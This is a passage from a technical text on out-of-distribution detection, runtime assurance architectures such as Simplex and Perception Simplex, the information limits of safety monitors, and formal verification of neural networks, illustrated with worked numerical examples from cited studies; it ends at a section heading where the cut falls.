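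Suppose a representation has two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 in training. The formula divides each number's difference from the class average by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. An input that differs from the average by 3 in the first number only gets (3 ÷ 1)² = 9. An input that differs by 10 in the second number only gets (10 ÷ 5)² = 4, so it counts as more familiar even though it is farther from the average.

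The maximum softmax probability uses the classifier's final scores instead. For each class *k*, the network computes a number *f*ₖ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The familiarity score is the largest softmax probability. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.8 and 1.5 give 0.41.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. If two familiar inputs score 0.9 and 0.7 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the familiar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

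AUROC does not show what happens at a particular threshold. A second measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs. That threshold may be too strict for continuous use, because a camera that takes 30 pictures per second would trigger about 90 false alarms per minute. A more lenient threshold would accept more unfamiliar inputs.

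Both scores are computed only from the representation, so two situations with the same representation get the same score. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that even the best decision rule cannot help when a decision-maker and its detector are both missing the same observation.

### Dogs that look like cats to the network

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier to 95 percent accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart, but the training task did not require the network to learn the difference.

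Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four networks that had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard picture collection, and tested them on three collections of unfamiliar pictures. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the network's representations of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, labelled as such. A real detector never has this advantage. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures when tested on ones it had not seen in training. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses these representations. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some pictures that a linear one cannot.

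Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they weigh useful and useless features alike. The researchers measured this loss by using the unfamiliar pictures to choose the 32 to 256 directions in the representation that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection made detection worse on the other two. Engineers would therefore have to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect before they could choose the right directions, although the detector was supposed to work without that knowledge.

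Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection also depends on what the network has learned to recognize. They trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether detectors could identify images with ink. One detector, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC 31.5 percent higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. Most of the 40 methods they tested performed worse on marks that did not resemble the objects of interest. Recoloring the same marks confirmed that the color caused the difference.

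They attribute this to many detectors giving less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Changes in color lie mostly along such directions. The effect applies to unfamiliar details that are hard to detect. When a color chart covered more than a tenth of the picture, detectors found it easily whatever its color. But a hazard to a train or an aircraft may cover far less than a tenth.

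The maximum softmax probability is also weak because it measures whether the network can decide between its classes. An ordinary picture that contains both a desk and a lamp gets a low score because two answers are right. Li and colleagues found that the score separated such pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the logits accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures at the 95 percent threshold. A language model trained to judge how two sentences relate accepted more than 92 percent of the sentence pairs from each of two other datasets.

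### Larger models, ensembles and other repairs

Larger models trained on more data learn more features, including some that happen to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues compared twelve models and found that detection improved slowly as models and training data grew. The largest was a version of DINOv2 trained on internet images, and with it the oracle's AUROC on the hardest collection was still more than 5 points below perfect. Encoders newer than this 2023 model may have reduced the gap.

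Another approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which rule fits the data, which shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, the networks might all agree, even though dogs would be as unfamiliar as before. In an experiment with a statistical approximation of such an ensemble, detection of unfamiliar inputs did get worse as the researchers added familiar data. But they approximated only the last layer. Whole networks can differ more, especially on unusual inputs such as D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated pictures, so their disagreements may still give some warning.

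Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar pictures to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but not of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects under changed conditions. A vehicle using this method could therefore become better at detecting unfamiliar objects but less reliable at recognizing familiar ones in rain or fog.

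Designers can instead add an extra class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans into that class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Many generative models estimate how likely an input is under the training distribution, which makes them seem better suited to the task, but that estimate alone can't establish that an input is unfamiliar. An input is probably unfamiliar if it is much more likely under some other distribution, and training data contain no information about that other distribution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86.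 A badly wrong model, centered far below 0, gives 0.92 because it ranks larger values as less familiar. If the unfamiliar inputs were centered on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. Which model detects unfamiliar inputs better therefore depends on where those inputs are.

### What the impossibility theorems say

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore study what any method could achieve when trained only on familiar inputs. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule as the training data grow, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

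If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, detection is unlearnable for any nontrivial set of rules. For example, half of the familiar inputs might be *a* and half *b*, while half of the unfamiliar inputs are *b* and half are *c*.

1. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, most *b*'s are familiar, and the best rule accepts *b*.
2. If nine inputs in ten are unfamiliar, most *b*'s are unfamiliar, and the best rule rejects *b*.
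3. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases. No algorithm can tell from them which rule is better.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable when the set of rules has limited complexity (a finite "VC dimension") but includes rules that accept infinitely many inputs. Ordinary neural networks have limited complexity in this sense. With fully connected networks and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel color pictures has 29,593 digits. Learnability in principle is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a real detector needs.

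Fang and colleagues also identify a condition that is necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best at both accepting its inputs and rejecting every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. This can hold when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

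Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a result about encoders that learn without labels. Such an encoder learns from a substitute task, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same picture. Their label-blindness theorem works as follows:

1. The input *x* consists of two independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The substitute task *y*₁ depends only on *x*₁, and the labels that define what is familiar depend only on *x*₂.
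2. Training minimizes *I*(*x*; *z*) − *β* · *I*(*z*; *y*₁), where *I* is mutual information, *z* is the representation and *β* sets the balance between the terms. The first term penalizes everything the representation keeps, and the second rewards what helps with the task.
3. Information about *x*₂ adds to the penalty and earns no reward. A representation that is sufficient for the task and minimizes this loss therefore has *I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0.
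4. The representation then contains no information about the labels, so no detector that reads it can tell familiar labels from new ones.

Choosing the training data by label does not help, because selecting on *x*₂ leaves *x*₁ unchanged. The guarantee of failure requires strict independence and full compression, which real networks only approximate. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested real detectors by training on three quarters of a dataset's classes and treating the rest as unfamiliar.

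On pictures of facial expressions, six detectors that learned from the training pictures without labels had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.55, while a classifier trained with the labels reached 0.71. A detector based on CLIP, the encoder trained on captions, reached 0.81 on car models and 0.85 on dishes, since captions often name these. Its best result on facial expressions was 0.59. Labels helped, but not enough for a safety function, because the classifier trained with them still accepted 81 to 89 percent of the unfamiliar pictures at the 95 percent threshold, depending on the dataset.

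Training with labels can also discard information about what type of picture the input is. If every training picture is a microscope image of tissue, the network never needs to recognize that a picture is a microscope image. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fully compressed representation then keeps no information about the type of picture. The paper also tests networks on ten datasets, each with only one type of picture. The figures below are the average share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepted at the 95 percent threshold.

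| Detector | New classes of the same type of picture | Other types of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures, classifier's features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then classifier's features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

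The classifiers had kept some useful information, since a detector with random scores would accept 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. But one detector for a network trained on colon tissue accepted 41 percent of chest X-rays. A filter using the unchanged DINOv2 encoder reduced this to 0.4 percent. The filter hardly changed how often the detector accepted inputs from new classes of the same type. These are harder to detect, and the railway's person without a vest resembles them.

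### Where detection works

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every distribution under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the distribution, so an algorithm may collect more data when the familiar inputs are more spread out.

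Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector can then draw a ball of radius *τ* around each training example and accept only inputs inside a ball. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the space. Other assumptions also make detection learnable:

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
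|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| They are more than *τ* apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of either changes at a limited rate | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
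| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than that of Fang and colleagues because it holds without any limit on how complex the rules can be. However many examples a detector has, unfamiliar inputs may lie in the gaps between them. The detector must either accept some of those inputs or reject many familiar ones.

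These results make the practical success of some detectors less surprising, but a guarantee may still require an enormous amount of data. Suppose familiar representations fill a cube in 20 dimensions, the size of the separate safety encoder's representation in the maze, and *τ* is half the cube's side length. Covering the cube would take at least 40 million balls of radius *τ*. Real data usually fill much less of the space, so fewer may be enough. More importantly, the gap must exist in the numbers the detector receives.

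Detectors can distinguish many visibly changed inputs from familiar ones. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) report consistently high AUROCs for several detectors when networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, received corrupted pictures, handwritten digits or butterflies. Such a detector could help recognize a broken camera or a dirty lens on a train without needing example images of these faults in advance.

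### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Even a perfect OOD detector would not necessarily catch the model's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. This scope includes some unfamiliar inputs and excludes some familiar ones.

In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and 80.4 percent after the researchers doubled the brightness. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 pictures of each kind and rejects exactly the brightened ones:

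| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened pictures, rejected | 804 | 196 |

The detector's AUROC is 1, but it rejects about four correct answers for every mistake it catches, and it misses 63 of the model's 259 mistakes, or 24 percent. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend grading monitors by how well they catch the model's mistakes.

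*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes separate monitors for a model that detects runways from the air. One checks whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another whether the picture resembles the training data, and a third whether the model is behaving abnormally. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a version of the third monitor that rejects a picture if the internal features the model relies on are absent. This could catch cases where the model confidently reports a runway that isn't there. But a closed runway still has edges and a threshold, so those features may all be present even if the model has never learned that a large X means the runway is closed.

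An alarm also does not show what is unusual or how to respond. A train might need to stop for a person but only slow down for a dirty lens. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, different unfamiliar distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of a single score. With ordinary detectors, they could identify the kind of shift much less accurately than they could detect that a shift had occurred. Their own detector takes several measurements while a generative model removes noise from the image step by step. It can classify kinds of shift it was trained on.

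The threshold raises a similar problem once the system is in use. Seasons change and cameras age, so engineers may want the detector to adjust its threshold to recent inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations with identical unlabeled data. In one, the familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly, and in the other, they are unchanged but mixed with unfamiliar inputs that have similar scores. Any procedure without labels sets the threshold in the same way in both situations, so it cannot adapt to the drift in the first and also keep out the unfamiliar inputs in the second.

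A hazard may not look unusual. The training data for the robot with the opaque bottle may include thousands of pictures of that bottle, some taken with rice inside and some without. Pictures of the full and empty bottle are then equally familiar, and a detector that reads only the camera accepts both. If someone puts a bright sticker on an empty bottle, the same detector may raise an alarm, even though tipping the bottle is safe.

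## Verified monitors around a learned component

In runtime assurance, engineers add a separate program, simple enough to verify, that checks each action the learned component proposes and overrides it if the check fails. This program tests for danger directly, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs compares an input with the training data and can miss a danger that looks familiar. Engineers don't need to know which distinctions the learned component has dropped, but the separate program needs its own access to them.

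### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. The fallback is a simpler controller whose designers have proved that it keeps the system safe when it starts from any condition in a stated range. A monitor estimates how close the system is to danger, and a switching rule gives control to the fallback when the system gets too close. The safety argument covers only the monitor, the rule and the fallback, so engineers can retrain the high-performance controller without redoing the argument.

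*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses this design, with a Simplex layer underneath the large general-purpose models that interpret images and plan actions for vehicles and robots.

The switching rule has to act early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes three nested sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which no harm has happened. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the high-performance controller in charge, and it has to lie inside the recoverable set.

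Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 7.5 m/s². It needs 26.7 meters to stop. At 20 meters from the wall, the car is undamaged and therefore in the safe set, but it can no longer avoid the crash, so it is outside the recoverable set. A monitor that waits until then to intervene is too late. Al-Eryani says that treating the safe and recoverable sets as the same is a common error in applied work.

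Readings and calculations also take time. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove that a monitor warns in time if it finishes each calculation within one interval between readings and looks ahead by the time the fallback needs plus two intervals. The car needs 2.7 seconds to stop, so with a reading every 0.1 seconds, its monitor has to look 2.9 seconds ahead. The car should therefore start braking about 31 meters from the wall. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) uses a related rule, which switches to the fallback when the remaining time margin falls to one interval. Engineers have to verify before operation that the fallback works from that point.

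The safety argument therefore depends on the danger being detectable from the monitor's input, the switch happening while the state is still recoverable, and the fallback having a safe action available. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single fault in a shared sensor, model or clock can undermine both the monitor's permission to proceed and the assumptions behind the fallback.

### A laser detector with a proof

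*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The researchers therefore designed a safety layer for one kind of fault, the failure to detect that an obstacle exists. The layer does not classify obstacles, because a car can avoid a collision using only information about which space is occupied.

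The safety layer uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams stacked one above another. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analyze an existing algorithm that goes through the points in each vertical column from the lowest beam upward. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one line to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle. The core of the proof distinguishes three cases:

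1. If at least two beams hit a vertical obstacle, the slope rises from 0° to 90° within two steps. At least one step is then 45° or more, so the algorithm always finds the obstacle.
2. If only one beam hits, the result depends on the line from the last point on the road to that hit. If the hit is 40 cm above the road and 2 meters beyond the last road point, the slope is 11° and the algorithm finds the obstacle. If the hit is only 30 cm high, the slope is 8.5° and the algorithm misses it.
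3. If no beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm cannot find it.

The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch them. The exact minimum height jumps up and down because there are only so many beams. The researchers therefore draw a straight line that is never below it. The algorithm is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

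*y* ≥ *k* · *x* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.25 meters. An obstacle 0.75 meters high is then certain to be found once it is within (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 0.01 = 50 meters.

This distance limits how fast the car may drive. Before the brakes respond, the car travels *v* · *L*, where *v* is its speed and *L* is the delay. It then needs another *v*² ÷ 2*a* to stop, where *a* is its deceleration. Both distances together have to fit into the detection distance *D*:

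*v* · *L* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* ≤ *D*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √((*a* · *L*)² + 2 · *a* · *D*) − *a* · *L*

With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the example gives these limits:

| Lowest obstacle the car must avoid | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 50 m | 96 km/h |
| 0.45 m | 20 m | 60 km/h |
| 0.35 m | 10 m | 41 km/h |
| 0.25 m or lower | None | None |

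Somebody has to decide which obstacles the car must avoid, and the proven speed limit depends on that choice. For their simulation, Bansal and colleagues chose an obstacle height of 0.75 meters, to represent the back of a sedan. With a delay of 0.01 seconds, they calculated a limit of 17.7 meters per second, or 64 km/h. The longest processing times they measured add up to about 0.05 seconds, not counting the wait for the next scan. Using that delay instead lowers the limit by less than 2 percent.

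The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which rules out very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. The lidar's range falls to about a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. If a range of 100 meters shrinks to 1 meter, the car in the example may drive at only 11 km/h. The obstacle must also be wide enough for the beams to hit it and either stationary or moving away from the car, and at least one beam must hit the road in front of it. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. A mistake in the later steps, which group the points and filter out false alarms, could still remove a real obstacle.

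The researchers tested the detector on 16 scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars in clear weather. An automatic comparison matched detections to 7,402 of the 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in ten the detector had split an obstacle into pieces. All ten were the same vehicle in consecutive frames, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than 7,565.

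The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the learned driving software reports. If the software missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer applies the brakes. The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. Below the safe speed, the safety layer matched the results of a car that braked from the start.

### Letting the two layers exchange information

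The only response of Perception Simplex is to brake, even when the car could drive around the obstacle. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce needless stops by letting information pass in both directions. The first change gives the learned software a second chance:

1. The learned software proposes an action.
2. The safety layer checks the action against its constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
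3. If it fails, the safety layer sends the constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, to the learned software, which proposes another action.
4. If the new action passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer applies its own safe action.

The resulting action provably satisfies the constraints under three assumptions. First, the check never passes an action that violates the constraints. Second, the system starts in a region where a safe action always exists, and that action keeps it in the region. Third, the safety layer is working within its stated limits. The result follows because the car carries out a proposed action only if it passed the check, and otherwise takes the fallback action, which is safe by assumption. Most of the engineering work therefore lies in justifying the assumptions. For a car, the second assumption includes the speed limit, because a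 car going too fast may have no safe action left.

Letting a planner try again after a rejection does no harm if the check never passes a bad action, but repeated attempts can defeat a statistical check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly passes 5 percent of bad actions. If a planner makes ten bad proposals and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. After fifty bad proposals, it is about 92 percent.

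Their solution is to approve a whole set of actions at once and count the approval as wrong if the set contains even one bad action, so it does not matter which action the planner picks. They prove that bad approved actions can be limited regardless of what the learned component proposes if and only if this error is limited. The limit holds even if someone replaces the component during operation, but the component must have no way to reach the motors or brakes except through the monitor.

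The second change in Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and DO-178C as prohibiting this, because a learned fault could then spread into the verified part. They propose a rule based on how the output relates to the function that the safety layer guards, which here is obstacle detection:

- The safety layer may use an output if neither function depends on the other. Their example is lane detection.
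- It may not use an output that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, such as a preprocessed image. One fault could then disable both the detector and its guard.
- They also exclude outputs that depend on the learned obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

With lane information, the safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The guarantee still holds if lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this assumption to the usual one that the brakes work, but engineers can measure how often brakes fail, while a learned lane detector may itself fail to distinguish cases that matter for safety. If it confuses old and new lane markings at roadworks, it may assign an obstacle in the car's own lane to an adjacent one, and the car then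 only releases the throttle where Perception Simplex would have braked. The researchers acknowledge that the risk is higher when lane and obstacle detection fail together, but they exclude this case from the guarantee. Their definition of independence also allows both functions to share an encoder, which makes a joint failure more likely.

They tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear weather with no traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned software's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighboring lane.

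| | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Time for completed routes, next lane | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

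The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. The lack of collisions is weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 30 percent. The case for safety therefore rests on the theorem and its assumptions. Because the driving software in CARLA could not accept constraints and propose a new action, the researchers tested the second chance in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They have not yet tested both changes together in one system.

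### The monitor's own missing distinctions

A monitor has fibers too, and its proof does not change this. It makes up for a distinction that the learned component lacks only if its own input contains that distinction. The laser detector meets this condition for some dangers but not for others:

| Situation | What the laser detector receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a track, with or without an orange vest | A tall shape in either case | It can find the person even if the learned component relies on vests |
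| A runway with a large painted X | Flat ground | It treats the runway as open |
| Ice on a road | Flat ground | It treats the road as dry |
| A rock or an empty box of the same size | The same shape | It reports an obstacle in both cases |
| Debris 20 cm high | One or two points, or none | It may miss the debris, because the height is below the line in the example |

In the case of the person on the track, a simple monitor can solve a problem that more training data might not, because the detector does not need to have learned anything about clothes. The train still has to stop in time. If it brakes at 1 m/s² and the detection distance is 100 meters, its maximum safe speed is about 51 km/h, and any delay before braking lowers that limit.

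Proving that an obstacle exists is also not enough if the right action depends on what the obstacle is. In Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops intervening as soon as the learned software also reports the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may avoid a worse collision with other vehicles, but the safety layer cannot determine when this is the case. However, the safety layer also does not intervene if the learned software reports a person in the right place, classifies the person as a drifting plastic bag and drives on.

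*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) measured how missing input affects a monitor. A simulated car received faulty commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its fuel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 percent of runs, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also received the checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining fuel detected faults in 59 percent of runs and raised the success rate to 73 percent.

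A monitor needs only enough information about the system to determine whether the limit it enforces has been exceeded. A weighbridge that measures a truck's total weight can enforce a limit on the total, but not a limit of 18 tonnes per axle, because a two-axle truck weighing 30 tonnes may carry 15 tonnes on each axle or 10 on one and 20 on the other.

Al-Eryani turns this idea into a condition for linear systems. When the readings are free of noise and tampering, a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting harmless operation if no hidden change in the state affects the quantity that defines safety. This condition is weaker than full observability. It is also necessary if the untrusted controller can drive the system into the hidden states.

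A monitor that does not meet the condition can still guarantee safety, but with needless interruptions. It has to switch to the fallback if any state that fits the readings lies outside the trigger set. The weighbridge would then have to turn away every 30-tonne truck. With noisy readings, even this monitor can fail if the noise makes it rule out the true state, so the safety argument has to include the probability of that error.

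Wan and colleagues extend the argument about fibers to situations that produce similar but not identical readings:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the probability that the monitor approves an unsafe action, and *β* is the probability that it fails to approve a useful safe one. *δ* measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution in both and 1 if they never overlap. For two bell curves whose centers are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, *δ* is about 0.04, so a monitor that approves at most 5 percent of unsafe actions must withhold approval from at least 91 percent of useful safe ones. This limit holds however the monitor processes the readings, so designers can relax it only by obtaining readings that better distinguish the two situations.

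### Needless stops and systems that cannot stop

Even a monitor with good readings will sometimes stop the system needlessly. If it makes ten checks per second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will cause about one needless stop every 28 hours of operation. That rate may be tolerable for a car driven an hour a day, but a fleet of 10,000 of these cars would have about 360 needless stops a day. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so a full safety argument also has to count the harm from false alarms.

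Cautious assumptions slow the system down even when there is no alarm. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Perception Simplex to a simulated air taxi that lands vertically. The air taxi can slow its descent at 4.69 m/s² under ideal conditions, but at only 1.34 m/s² in the worst case considered, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines. Without any delay, the safe speed grows with the square root of the deceleration, so planning for the worst case nearly halves it.

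The researchers therefore estimated the available deceleration continuously during the descent, which shortened a landing from 100 meters by 34 percent. But if a gust suddenly reduces the available deceleration, the air taxi may exceed its new speed limit until it slows down. The guarantee does not hold during that time, although a collision would also require an undetected obstacle within a narrow range of distances.

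The safety argument for runtime assurance requires states in which the fallback can keep the system safe. One objection is that an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait as a car can at the roadside, but the safe state need not be a stop. It may be a hover for an air taxi or a holding pattern for an airliner. In the landing study, the air taxi halts its descent and hovers if the learned software misses an obstacle in its path. It resumes the landing if the obstacle moves away or the software detects it. Otherwise, a person has to take over, possibly by remote control.

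This kind of safety is temporary, as the objection says. A hovering air taxi uses up its battery, so the assumption that a safe action always exists eventually fails. Suppose a remote pilot needs up to three minutes to take over and two more to land. The air taxi then has to begin its hover with at least five minutes of energy left, and the monitor has to track the battery as well as the obstacles. *Physical AI* adds that reaching a safe state does not complete the task. The designers therefore have to plan how the flight continues from there.

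An airliner can abort its approach to a closed runway, but something has to trigger the abort. The laser detector would not trigger it, because the X painted on the runway is flat. The designers would need a monitor with a different input, such as an up-to-date list of closed runways from the airport.

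## What a formal proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can also use neural network verification to try to prove something about the learned component itself. They specify a set of inputs and a requirement for the output. A program then tries either to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. A proof covers even the inputs in the set that random tests would almost never hit, but somebody has to write both the set and the requirement as formulas.

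### A proof for two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

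| | *x*₁ from 0 to 1 | *x*₁ from 0 to 0.5 | *x*₁ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| *h*₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| *x*₂ − *x*₁ | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| *y* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

The first column gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. It isn't a counterexample either, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ can never both be 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats the neurons separately. Splitting the range of *x*₁ in half lowers the limit to 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. If the requirement were *y* ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, because the inputs 1 and 0 give *y* = 1.

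An exact method splits the analysis into cases according to whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. The network is a linear formula in each case, but 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Tools can rule out most of them, though not always fast enough. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) compares exact and approximate analysis on networks of this size. For one property, the exact analysis exceeded its 48-hour limit on three networks, while the approximate analysis could prove the property for only some of them.

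### Collision avoidance from a few numbers

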